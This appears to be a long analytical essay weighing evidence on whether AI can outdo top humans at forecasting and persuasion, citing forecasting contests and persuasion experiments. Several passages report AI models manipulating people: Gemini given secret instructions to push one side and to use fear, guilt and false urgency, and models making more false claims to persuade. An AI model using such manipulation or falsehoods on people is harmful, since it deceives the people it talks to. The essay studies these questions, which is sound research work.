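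This comparison shows that world events are easier to predict than football matches. But always saying 50 per cent is a very low standard for Metaculus, where many questions ask about unlikely changes. If 30 per cent of the events happened, someone who said 30 per cent every time would score 0.21 instead of 0.25 without knowing anything about the individual questions. The comparison also doesn't show how much further forecasters could improve on 0.12, because all of the remaining error might be irreducible.

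Reeves and his colleagues had anticipated the objection about close matches and repeated the football analysis using only games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record. The model that ignored the teams' records did worse than before, with an error of 15.1 points. But the model that used them had an error of 13.5 and one of the markets 13.0, so the market's advantage was still only about 4 per cent. Evenly matched teams therefore can't fully explain why the markets gained so little. Alexander's better argument is that geopolitics is a different subject, and that nobody has measured how far the Pros beat a simple statistical model on elections and wars.

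As with weather forecasts, a reduction in error that looks small on a single day's forecast may also add months of useful warning. According to Hindustan Times, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days.

The room for improvement probably varies a lot between questions. Alexander suggests that someone who truly understood AI and economics might be able to predict with little uncertainty whether, for example, AI will take most human jobs by 2050. He reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September. A single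 miss like this could be chance, but underestimating progress every year suggests that better forecasts were possible.

### Three estimates of the ceiling

Alexander then tries to estimate how good a forecaster could be, using a scale adapted from Metaculus scores. The average person is at 0, professional superforecasters are at about 35, and a perfect forecaster would be at 100. He puts the best AI forecasters at about 30 and Samotsvety, a team of especially successful forecasters with good tools, at 40 to 50. Some of these figures come from rough arithmetic he did with AI help, and he warns readers not to rely on them too heavily.

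One estimate assumes that the best possible AI would improve on the best humans by as much as the 2010 markets improved on simple models. The markets reduced the root-mean-square error, which Reeves used, by 3 to 6 per cent. This is a reduction of about 6 to 12 per cent in the Brier score, which squares the error. Alexander converts this to his scale and gets 56. But the figure describes one advance in forecasting sport and films, and we can't infer from it how large the next advance in forecasting politics will be, or whether it will be the last.

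Another estimate uses Samotsvety's lead over ordinary professionals. If professionals are at 35 and Samotsvety is at 50, another improvement of the same size would reach 65. But the 50 comes from Samotsvety's own track record page, which Alexander describes as something of an advertisement. One of his reviewers thought 40 was more realistic in messy conditions. The lead would then be only 5 points, and another improvement of that size would reach 45.

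The highest estimate comes from an analogy with chess. Alexander puts the best human players about three pawns short of perfect play, which he takes to be three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He equates Samotsvety's lead over the professionals with that gap, triples it, and gets about 85, but doesn't show the arithmetic. Adding three times Samotsvety's lead of 15 to its 50 would give 95. With the reviewer's figure of 40 for Samotsvety, the lead shrinks to 5 and the result is only 55.

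The chess comparison is valid only if the best humans are about as far from the limit in forecasting as in chess, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. Even within chess, the size of the handicap depends on how much time the human has. The three estimates illustrate how large an advance might be, but none of them measures the limit on forecasting.

### What it means to move a 50 per cent market to 54

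To make the scores easier to interpret, Alexander imagines an event that a prediction market puts at 50 per cent and that then happens. Depending on the estimate used, he finds that the best possible AI would have given it an average probability of 54, 56 or 62 per cent. These figures look disappointing, partly because they are averages over many questions.

Suppose that events priced at 50 per cent happen half the time. A better forecaster could divide them into likelier and less likely ones. Let it say 0.5 + *d* for half of them and 0.5 − *d* for the other half, and suppose that these probabilities are right. The events that happen come more often from the likelier half, so the average forecast for them is

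(0.5 + *d*)(0.5 + *d*) + (0.5 − *d*)(0.5 − *d*) = 0.5 + 2*d*²

For an average of 0.54, *d* must be about 0.14. The AI would therefore forecast 64 per cent or 36 per cent for events to which the market gives a probability of 50 per cent. Its Brier score on these questions would be lower by *d*², or 0.02. The table gives the same calculation for all three estimates, and its last column shows the lead over the market on the scale that Metaculus uses for bots and Pros.

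| Basis of the estimate | Best possible score | Average forecast for events that happen | Individual forecasts | Brier score, market's 0.25 | Lead in Metaculus points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets' lead over simple models | 56 | 54% | 36% or 64% | 0.23 | 4.1 |
| Samotsvety's lead over professionals | 65 | 56% | 33% or 67% | 0.22 | 6.1 |
| Engines' lead over chess champions | 85 | 62% | 26% or 74% | 0.19 | 12.5 |

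Even the lowest estimate would make a noticeable difference to someone deciding whether to insure against an event. It is also about as large as the superforecasters' lead over GPT-4.5 in October 2025, although that lead was averaged over questions of every kind. An AI's average lead over all questions would probably be smaller than the table suggests, because there is much less uncertainty to remove when a market is at 95 per cent.

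By the standard of chess, though, all these leads are modest. A forecaster who gives a 64 per cent chance when the market price implies 50 will still look worse than the market on 36 per cent of those questions. A single election could not show that the forecaster was dramatically superhuman, and it might take hundreds of questions to show that the forecaster was better than the market at all.

### How to tell a tie from a lead

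Two forecasters with equal Brier scores can't both have reached the limit if they disagree. For any outcome, the squared error of their average forecast equals the average of their squared errors minus a quarter of the squared difference between their forecasts. If the bots and the Pros tie but typically differ by 10 percentage points, averaging their forecasts lowers the Brier score by 0.0025. That proves there was some room for improvement, though very little. They would have to differ by about 28 points for averaging to lower the score by 0.02.

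The bots also have room to improve. According to Telling the Future, they can't read some web pages that humans can, which should be relatively easy to fix, but their occasional overconfidence will be harder to fix. Developers can test changes repeatedly on past questions by giving a model only the information available at the time, whereas a person can't forget what happened. This gives bots something like the practice that chess engines get from self-play, but it is less effective because history happened only once and the models' training data may include the outcomes.

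A contest would need enough questions to detect a clear AI lead. If scores vary as much as they did in spring 2026, about 100 questions would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true lead of 5 Metaculus points, and about 650 would give the same chance of detecting a lead of 2 points. The summer interval is wider, so these numbers may be too low. Enough of the questions would also have to be about elections, wars and treaties, because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction doesn't cover share prices or Tesla's car deliveries.

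Metaculus says that its Pros use language models too, and cites an experiment in which 991 people forecast 24 to 28 per cent more accurately with an assistant based on an older model, GPT-4 Turbo. If the Pros keep adopting better AI tools, the gap between their scores and the bots' could stay close to zero while both improve, and we might wrongly conclude that both had reached the limit of what can be predicted. The prediction allowed the humans only simple tools, so the superforecasters' 2024 forecasts are still useful despite their age, because the AI help available then was much weaker. The Institute's new round would be most informative if some of the superforecasters worked without AI.

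A plateau would be harder to establish than a lead. Between spring and summer 2026 the bot team gained only one point on the Pros. Bots running a standard prompt had been improving by about 0.9 points a month on a related Metaculus scale, which would be 3.6 points over four months. The uncertainty in the measured change is also about 3.6 points, so the bots may have kept improving at the same rate or stopped improving altogether. Several more seasons without a gain, against humans whose tools had not improved, would be good evidence for Reeves's view. Alexander expects the answer to be fairly clear within a year and decisive within two. In August he put the chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70 per cent.

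A gap between AI and human forecasters might show sooner on longer-range and less familiar questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that in tests about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these. Nobody has yet been able to test AI forecasts over decades. AI could therefore take a clear lead on the short-range questions in today's contests while people remain better at some of the forecasts governments most need.

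Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far. No published contest shows AI clearly ahead of a trained human team, and the 2026 critique *ai is not normal technology* was premature in saying that the evidence was already falsifying the prediction. But their reason for the prediction, that humans are essentially at the limit, has much less support. We would expect a tie if humans were at the limit, but also for a season or two if AI were overtaking them. The bots' rapid improvement between 2025 and 2026 makes a small but real AI lead more likely than not. Whether that would refute the prediction depends on how large a lead counts as "meaningful". A lead of 4 Metaculus points over a team without AI help, on several hundred geopolitical questions, would be a reasonable threshold.

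## Do AI systems persuade better than skilled humans?

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuasion. The prediction covers only persuading people to act against their own self-interest, but experiments on other kinds of persuasion test the idea behind it, that good human persuaders are already close to a limit. Although AI has so far only tied with the best human forecasters, it has been more persuasive in written conversations with strangers than every group of people researchers have recruited for comparison.

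In these experiments, people typically rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchange messages with a persuader, and then rate it again. If their final ratings average 58 and a control group's average 50, the persuasive effect is 8 points. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, compares a 10-point shift to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and walking out lukewarm about it.

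### Contests with ordinary people

In early experiments, the human persuaders had no special skill. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), online survey workers held short text debates on questions such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. Each worker faced either another worker or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The researchers assigned opponents and sides at random and paid everyone the same fee (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, working paper), so participants earned nothing extra for being persuasive and might have had to defend a view they disliked.

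In some of the debates, the persuader received personal details about their opponent, such as age and political affiliation. With these details, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human in 64.4 per cent of the comparisons that weren't ties. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of about 100 points, which would be modest in chess. Without the details, GPT-4 had a smaller lead, which chance could explain. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that the details made a significant difference, but withdrew this claim in an *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error. GPT-4's lead may therefore depend less on personal information than they first thought.

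*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders in a quiz. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they recommended, which was sometimes wrong. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent right. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 62.4 per cent with a human and 55.1 per cent with Claude. Claude therefore lowered accuracy by about twice as much. When the persuader argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 78.0 per cent with a human and 82.4 per cent with Claude.

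These opponents had an incentive, but they were survey workers who had not been selected for skill. Even against them, DeepSeek v3 had no significant overall lead. Claude's lead was about 13 percentage points on the first quiz question and shrank by about one point with each further question, while the humans stayed as persuasive as they were at the start. Quiz takers who had confidently rejected a wrong answer from Claude were less likely to follow its later advice. An AI that people meet repeatedly may therefore lose some of the advantage it has in a single conversation.

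Other early results conflicted. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation between studies to context. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that AI and humans were about equally persuasive on average across the meta-analysis's seven studies, and that the results depended on the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

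### Debate champions and canvassers

The strongest evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments in which humans or AIs tried to persuade a total of 6,923 people. The first three were about ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy or allowing more immigrants. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the people being persuaded didn't know whether their partner was a human or an AI.

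The table shows the effect of each group of human persuaders, in points on the 100-point scale, and how much larger the AI's effect was.

| Human persuaders | How the researchers chose them | Humans' effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 survey workers | representative of the UK | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected survey workers | roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
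| 19 professional canvassers | from a UK fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | semi-finalists or better in major international competitions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters | returned after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, voted on which policies to argue for, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. They earned a bonus for each conversation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers competed for the same prizes but had only a week's notice, no paid preparation and no bonus, so comparing the AI with them is a less demanding test.

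The AI's effect was about 13 points, 4.6 points more than the debaters'. That lead was larger than the debaters' 3.6-point lead over ordinary survey workers. Before coaching, the three skilled groups scored between 6.9 and 8.3, although they had acquired their skill in very different ways. The AI's result shows that persuasive effects can go well above 8 points, which the human scores alone might have suggested was about the limit.

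Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign that even the best individual humans were as good as the AI. They made 318 estimates for individual persuaders, and none was above the AI's average. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater. Because each person had only a limited number of conversations, the researchers adjusted unusual results towards the group average, which could understate an exceptional persuader's ability. Without this adjustment, three persuaders appeared significantly better than the AI, but chance could easily produce three such results among so many people.

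The AI also did better among people who had opposed the policy beforehand. After talking to the AI, 48 per cent of them supported the policy, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI had lost most of its lead and was ahead by 1.5 points. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, so the AI's effect had lasted at least as well as theirs.

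### The donation experiment

Persuading people to give money is harder than changing their survey answers. In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from the firm AppcoUK competed against Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. The canvassing team had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

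The first version of the paper, from June 2026, reported that the AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence, compared with a conversation about something else. The revised version gives 21.3 and 6.6 pence, so some accounts describe the AI as nearly three times as effective and others as more than three times.

The ratio is much less certain than the difference. In the June analysis, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the canvassers' effect ran from 0 to 12.8 pence, so the true ratio could be far from three. The interval for the AI's lead was 6.4 to 15.1 pence. That lead is large as a share of £1, but we can't tell from it what would happen with larger sums. The team's earlier donors had given an average of about £36, and people may treat a monthly payment from their own bank account very differently from a small bonus they have just received.

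The AI persuaded more people to give and obtained larger gifts from those who did. Although the researchers had told it only to explain what a donation would achieve, participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven methods of persuasion they were asked about, including arousing emotion and helping them plan to give. They also found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. But the effect on donations had disappeared by the later follow-up.

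### What makes AI messages persuasive?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes some AI systems more persuasive than others. The study tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. The table gives the gain from each change, on the same 100-point scale.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
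| Ten times as much computation in a model's initial training | 1.6 |
| Choosing replies with a model that predicts persuasion, for open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, for commercial models | 0.6 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Telling the model to give facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information about the listener, or training it to use such information | 0.4 |

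The researchers trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model then wrote at least a dozen replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This resembles how AI systems search for proofs, though predicting a reply's effect is less reliable than checking a proof in Lean. The method still made a small open model, which can run on a laptop, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no significant difference to their persuasiveness.

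Models were most persuasive when told to provide plenty of facts and evidence. This worked better than telling them to use stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. The moral appeals were less effective than simply telling the model to be persuasive. The instructions and training methods that increased persuasion also tended to increase the number of factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This is a correlation, but *AI chatbots can influence voters* (Vanguard, 2025) reports experiments in which chatbots were far less persuasive to voters when researchers told them not to use facts.

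When models made more claims, they also made more false ones. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62 per cent of its claims when told to give facts, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The inaccuracy seems to be a side effect of making so many claims, not the reason the messages persuade. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it became no more persuasive.

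Listeners do little to discourage false claims. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether people thought their partner had made things up, and true and false claims were about equally persuasive. This gives an advantage to any persuader, human or AI, who doesn't stop to check facts. But some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, so an AI can out-persuade a human without being less truthful.

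Personal information helps surprisingly little, given that tailoring a message to each reader seems like something a machine should do especially well. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) also found that a neutral assistant persuaded people at least as much as any tailored version. Perhaps age and party membership are poor guides to which argument will work on a particular person. The persuader can learn more in a conversation and answer the listener's objections. In the 2025 experiments, conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than 200-word messages by the same models.

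### Do larger models persuade better?

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) gave open models of different sizes the same further training and found that each tenfold increase in computation added about 1.8 points. The gains followed roughly a straight line against the logarithm of computation, as chess ratings do, with no sudden plateau. The estimate for all models together implies that a hundredfold increase would add only 3.2 points.

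The researchers found no reliable benefit from size among commercial models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, although outside estimates suggest that GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 are considerably larger. Differences in how developers train their models can easily outweigh a difference in size.

The 2026 experiments included newer models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the AI's average effect was about 13 points. The 2025 paper estimated that the best combination of model, instructions, training and personal information would reach 15.9 points. Newer models have not clearly exceeded that estimate, but the comparison is rough because the 2026 conversations were longer, the policies were different and the control group also had a conversation.

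Extra facts seem to bring diminishing returns. In one of the 2026 experiments, the AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers limited its speed and message length. The extra 25 claims came with an extra 4.2 points, or 0.17 points per claim, compared with 0.3 in the 2025 study. If every doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount, each adds about 2.6 points. The next doubling would require 74 claims in one conversation, which is nearly 4,000 words at the AI's usual density, and few people would read them all.

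This limit applies to persuading people with more facts, and a future model might find better arguments instead. The experiments also did not include models released since the summer, such as GPT-6 Astra. But just making today's models larger, or having them say more, seems unlikely to give AI the kind of lead over humans that it has in chess.

### Better arguments or faster typing?

In the first of the 2026 experiments, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. To test how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made an AI write replies of about 51 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

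The limited AI was still as good as some of the world's best debaters after weeks of preparation, so its arguments can't have been poor. But word for word, they were apparently no better than the debaters' arguments, and the AI's advantage without the limits came from delivering more of them. The experiment changed speed and length together, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

Patience can't explain the unlimited AI's lead over the debaters either. The limited AI's conversations lasted as many turns as the unlimited AI's and more turns than the debaters', but it only tied with the debaters.

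The number of facts explains only part of the outcome. The coached debaters made about 4.6 factual claims per conversation, by a rough calculation from the paper's figures, while the limited AI made about 12 in roughly the same total number of words (300). If only the number of facts mattered, the AI should have won, so the debaters must have made up for it in some other way, perhaps by choosing more relevant facts or explaining them better. Humans may therefore still be slightly better at using each fact, even though they can't produce as many.

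Coaching did little to close the gap. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters practised against the AI, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and could check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and used about 50% more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. They had learned what worked, but still had to remember facts and type them.

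In the terms of Narayanan's slide, a computational limit caused the gap between the champions and the AI, as in chess. Intrinsic limits on persuasion may still exist, but they don't explain this gap.

More time would help a human only if the listener were willing to wait. A team might do better, with several people finding facts and typing while a champion debater decided what to say, but nobody appears to have tested this. A debater could also let an AI draft the replies, but a tie with an AI opponent would then show little about human ability, as in forecasting.

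The gap might be much smaller in speech. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, but people commonly speak at around 150. At that speed, they could say nearly 240 words in 95 seconds, not far short of the AI's usual reply. An AI that had to speak at a pace people could follow would lose most of its speed advantage, though it would still have better recall. The canvassers' experience may also help them more when they can hear the other person's voice. The evidence covers only text, and the revised paper's title limits its claim to "text-based dialogue".

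For the same reason, AI's lead in live conversation in these experiments isn't good evidence that it writes more persuasive essays than the best humans, although it may. A writer who has a month to prepare an article can look up every fact and revise every sentence, so typing speed hardly matters.

### What the critics dispute

The main critics accept that AI was more persuasive in the experiments. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion", because the participants had agreed to pay attention and may not have held their views strongly. Simon also thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Tadepalli reports that when one campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections used AI chatbots to text voters, only 1.7 per cent replied.

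This is a good reason to doubt that the same effects would appear in an election, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI persuades better than humans, since the human persuaders in the experiments had equally attentive listeners. A response rate of 1.7 per cent also doesn't show that human volunteers sending the same texts would have received more replies.

The experiments left out getting people's attention, which is part of a canvasser's skill. Someone who is good at stopping strangers in the street could raise more money than an AI that is better at the conversation that follows. The experiments also paired strangers, so they don't show whether an AI could compete with a friend or a family doctor. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the groups they tested. No independent team appears to have repeated the contests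 with champions and canvassers.

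## How far can any persuader change what people believe and do?

The people in the AI persuasion experiments had agreed to talk to a stranger, and most only had to mark their opinion on a slider afterwards. Outside experiments, persuaders face obstacles that better arguments can't remove.

Suppose a council sends 10,000 households a leaflet urging them to replace their gas boilers with heat pumps. Perhaps 3,000 read it, 600 find it convincing, 200 still intend to act a month later, and 20 buy a heat pump. If the leaflet convinced twice as many readers, 40 households might buy one. But a more convincing leaflet still wouldn't reach the 7,000 households that threw it away unread, or help people who agree with it but can't afford a heat pump.

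Prior beliefs limit the effect of good evidence too. By the rules of probability,

odds after the message = odds before it × (chance of the message if the claim is true ÷ chance of the message if it is false)

A message that is ten times more likely if a claim is true than if it is false should raise a person's confidence in the claim from 50 per cent to 91 per cent, but from 1 per cent to only 9 per cent.

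The same formula shows why distrust is an obstacle to persuasion. If a salesman is equally likely to praise a good car or a bad one, his praise shouldn't change a buyer's opinion of the car. Distrust could restrict a superhuman persuader more than an ordinary one. If listeners know that an AI can make an equally impressive case for either side, an impressive case gives them no reason to think its side is right, and they should respond only to claims they can check. Real listeners are less careful. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

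### What campaign experiments found

American elections are a good place to measure these obstacles, because campaigns spend heavily on persuasion and researchers have often studied the results. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. In a typical experiment, a campaign contacted randomly chosen voters by post, by phone or on the doorstep, and the researchers compared their choice of candidate with that of voters the campaign had not contacted.

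In the earlier studies, contact within two months of a general election persuaded about one voter in 800, and the top of the 95 per cent confidence interval was about one in 175. The nine new experiments, all on doorstep canvassing, also found an average effect of about zero.

Kalla and Broockman argue that campaigns have little effect by the autumn because voters have already heard the arguments they care to remember, and the candidates' party labels settle the choice for most of them. Votes on ballot measures, where people decide on a policy and no party label appears, fit this explanation. Contact changed those votes by an average of 3.2 percentage points. The experiments rule out the possibility that opponents' replies cancelled out each campaign's efforts, because the opponent didn't know which voters were in the control group and couldn't reply only to the others.

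Campaigns can also persuade people early in a general election, but the effect fades. In one experiment, television advertisements raised a candidate's support by 5.4 points at first, but researchers detected no effect later. In another, leaflets initially gained 3.0 points, and that gain also disappeared.

Persuasion sometimes lasts longer. Broockman and Kalla reported in 2016 that ten-minute doorstep conversations in Miami reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they had named. The reduction was about a fifth and showed no sign of fading after two months. The difference may arise because voters keep hearing from both parties until election day, while few people regularly hear new defences of their conspiracy theory.

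### Why an average near zero leaves room for better messages

An average effect describes the messages that campaigns sent and the voters they sent them to. If 99 leaflets have no effect and one persuades five readers in every hundred, the average effect is 0.05 percentage points, and anyone who looks only at the average will miss the leaflet that worked.

Kalla and Broockman's data show little sign of such a leaflet. The effect of contact close to a general election varied between experiments by little more than chance would produce. But the data cover only what human campaigns have tried, and Kalla and Broockman leave open the possibility that someone will develop more persuasive messages.

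The average also hides differences between voters. Working America, the organisation that ran the nine new experiments, used early tests to find groups of voters who responded to its canvassers and then concentrated on them. In a summary of the research, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that in one state this approach gained 5.6 more votes per hundred conversations than choosing voters by polling and intuition. The method is expensive and found persuadable groups in only some elections.

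Measuring how much messages differ in their effects requires testing many of them on similar voters. In 2018 and 2020, dozens of left-leaning campaigns paid the company Swayable to run such tests on their advertisements, and in 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues analysed all 617 advertisements in the archive. The table shows how far the average advertisement moved people's stated choice of candidate, in percentage points, and how much the true effects varied. The variation figures include a correction from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. The last two columns estimate the effect of the best advertisement out of 100 or 10,000, assuming that the effects follow a bell curve and that perfect tests could identify the best one.

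| Elections | Average effect | Standard deviation | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 | 1.4 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Choosing the best of 100 advertisements at least roughly doubles the effect. Choosing the best of 10,000 written by a machine would add only about another 30 per cent. A machine might also write better advertisements on average, but we can't tell from the archive how much better.

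Hewitt and colleagues also checked whether an advertisement's features, such as its tone, speaker or use of facts, predicted how well it worked. The features explained at most 39 per cent of the variation in effects on vote choice, and none of it in the presidential race. So people who have made political advertisements for decades have no reliable theory of which ones will work. They could clearly learn more about persuasion, though in a presidential race even perfect knowledge would gain them only about a point.

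These effects also come from surveys in which people watched an advertisement and answered questions straight afterwards. The researchers estimate that effects in a real campaign are about a hundred times smaller, so an advertisement that shifts 1.5 per cent of votes in a survey would shift about 0.015 per cent in a real campaign. Doubling that effect could still decide a very close election, but most voters wouldn't notice that the campaign had become more persuasive.

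The AI Futures Project thinks that ordinary persuaders don't show where the limit is. It asks whether someone who had seen only their native village could have predicted people as charismatic as Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan. They probably couldn't have, but fame exaggerates how much such people change each listener's mind. Reagan won one of the largest landslides in American history in 1984, when the economy was growing strongly, and about two in five voters still chose his opponent. Much of his influence came from the number of people who heard him. An AI could talk to even more people, but this would not make it more persuasive in any one conversation.

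### Are people hard to fool?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that evolution made people hard to persuade against their interests. If our ancestors had believed whatever they heard, liars would have exploited them until they were better off not listening. Since people still listen to each other, they must have ways of telling useful messages from harmful ones. Mercier thinks we compare a claim with what we already believe, weigh the reasons for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and shares our interests.

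In his view, propaganda mostly succeeds when it tells people what they already want to hear, and strange beliefs spread most easily when nobody has to act on them. In 2016, many Americans said they believed that a pizzeria in Washington was holding children captive, but only one man went there with a rifle to free them.

If Mercier is right, Narayanan and Kapoor had a good reason to limit their prediction to actions against people's own interests, because listeners should be most careful about those. The campaign experiments also fit his theory, but they are a weak test of it because a voter has almost nothing to lose from a single vote.

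Fraud is harder to reconcile with Mercier's view. In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal builds a friendship or romance by text message over weeks or months and then steers the victim towards a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked in these operations, most of them trafficking survivors. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to the paper, criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency over four years through accounts linked to scams.

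Such losses can occur even if most people are hard to fool. The criminals contact huge numbers of strangers and drop those who seem too poor or too suspicious. Suppose one person in 10,000 loses $100,000. The fraud then earns an average of $10 per person contacted, which may be very profitable if each contact costs a few cents. Yet an experiment that exposed 1,000 random people to the same fraud would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding no victims.

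Cults show a similar pattern. The sociologist Eileen Barker found that about nine in ten people who attended the Unification Church's workshops in Britain in the late 1970s did not join, and that most of those who joined left within a few years. But a group can greatly change the few who stay. More than 900 people died at the Jonestown settlement in Guyana in 1978, many of them by drinking poison on the orders of their leader, Jim Jones. Others, including the children, had no real choice.

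Mercier's argument therefore works better for the average person than for the most susceptible. It also depends on careful listeners having something reliable to check. Our ancestors rarely dealt with strangers who could fabricate an entire bank, as some criminals now can. Victims of investment fraud often check by withdrawing some of their money, and the criminals let the first withdrawals through. A more cautious investor might make a larger test withdrawal and become even more confident.

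### What counts as acting against one's own interest?

Narayanan and Kapoor don't define "against their own self-interest" in their prediction. One reasonable definition is an action that leaves people worse off by their own standards and that they would have refused to take if they had known the relevant facts.

By this definition, giving 20 pence to Save the Children is not usually against the donor's interest. She has less money, but she wanted to help children and believes, probably correctly, that she did. If self-interest meant only money, the donation experiment would already count against the prediction, because AI raised more than professional canvassers did.

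Losing one's savings to a fraud counts, even though the victim expected to profit. People seldom harm themselves knowingly, so the prediction would cover very little if it excluded cases where the victim was deceived about what was in his interest.

The most direct recent experiments are in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, which had secret instructions to argue for one side of a policy, one of two investment funds or one of two food supplements. Others read cards that favoured one side. Everyone then had a chance to act, for example by signing a petition or risking a small bonus on their chosen investments.

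The AI changed beliefs more than the cards did in finance and, less strongly, in public policy. Its results were weakest in health. There, when it wasn't told to manipulate people, it was worse than the cards at strengthening existing beliefs.

Actions were harder to change than beliefs. The researchers tested two actions in each field, and the AI had a detectable advantage in only two of the six. More people signed a petition for the policy it supported and put their bonus into their investment plan. It didn't make people detectably more willing to donate to a campaign group, give up part of their bonus for a supplement, or consult a financial or health adviser.

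In the policy conversations, telling the model to use manipulative tactics such as fear, guilt and false urgency did not change more minds, though it raised the share of its messages containing them from 8.8 to 30.3 per cent. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change beliefs. Mercier would expect this, but it is only a correlation, and the model may have used these tactics more on people who were already resisting.

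This study can't settle the prediction, because it compared the AI with cards instead of skilled human persuaders. The actions also weren't clearly harmful. The researchers randomly chose which fund the AI would recommend, and one fund might be right for a cautious saver and the other for a young investor. Akbulut and colleagues say that causing participants real harm would be ethically indefensible.

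The quiz experiment by Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues tests the prediction more directly in one way, because people who accepted wrong answers lost money they could have earned, which was against their interest by almost any definition. Claude misled participants about twice as effectively as paid human persuaders did, but those persuaders had no training, and the losses were small. The evidence so far leans against the prediction when the stakes are low. No experiment has tested it with high stakes, and ethics committees will probably never allow one.

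### Long relationships and trust

The journalist Timothy Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks the idea of a machine with a "persuasiveness superpower" misunderstands how persuasion works. In a reply to a reader, he argues that people are easiest to persuade when they trust the speaker and feel connected to them. He says persuasion works better face to face than by phone, and better by phone than in text. An AI starts with no friends and can't meet anyone in person, so he expects it to be at a huge disadvantage.

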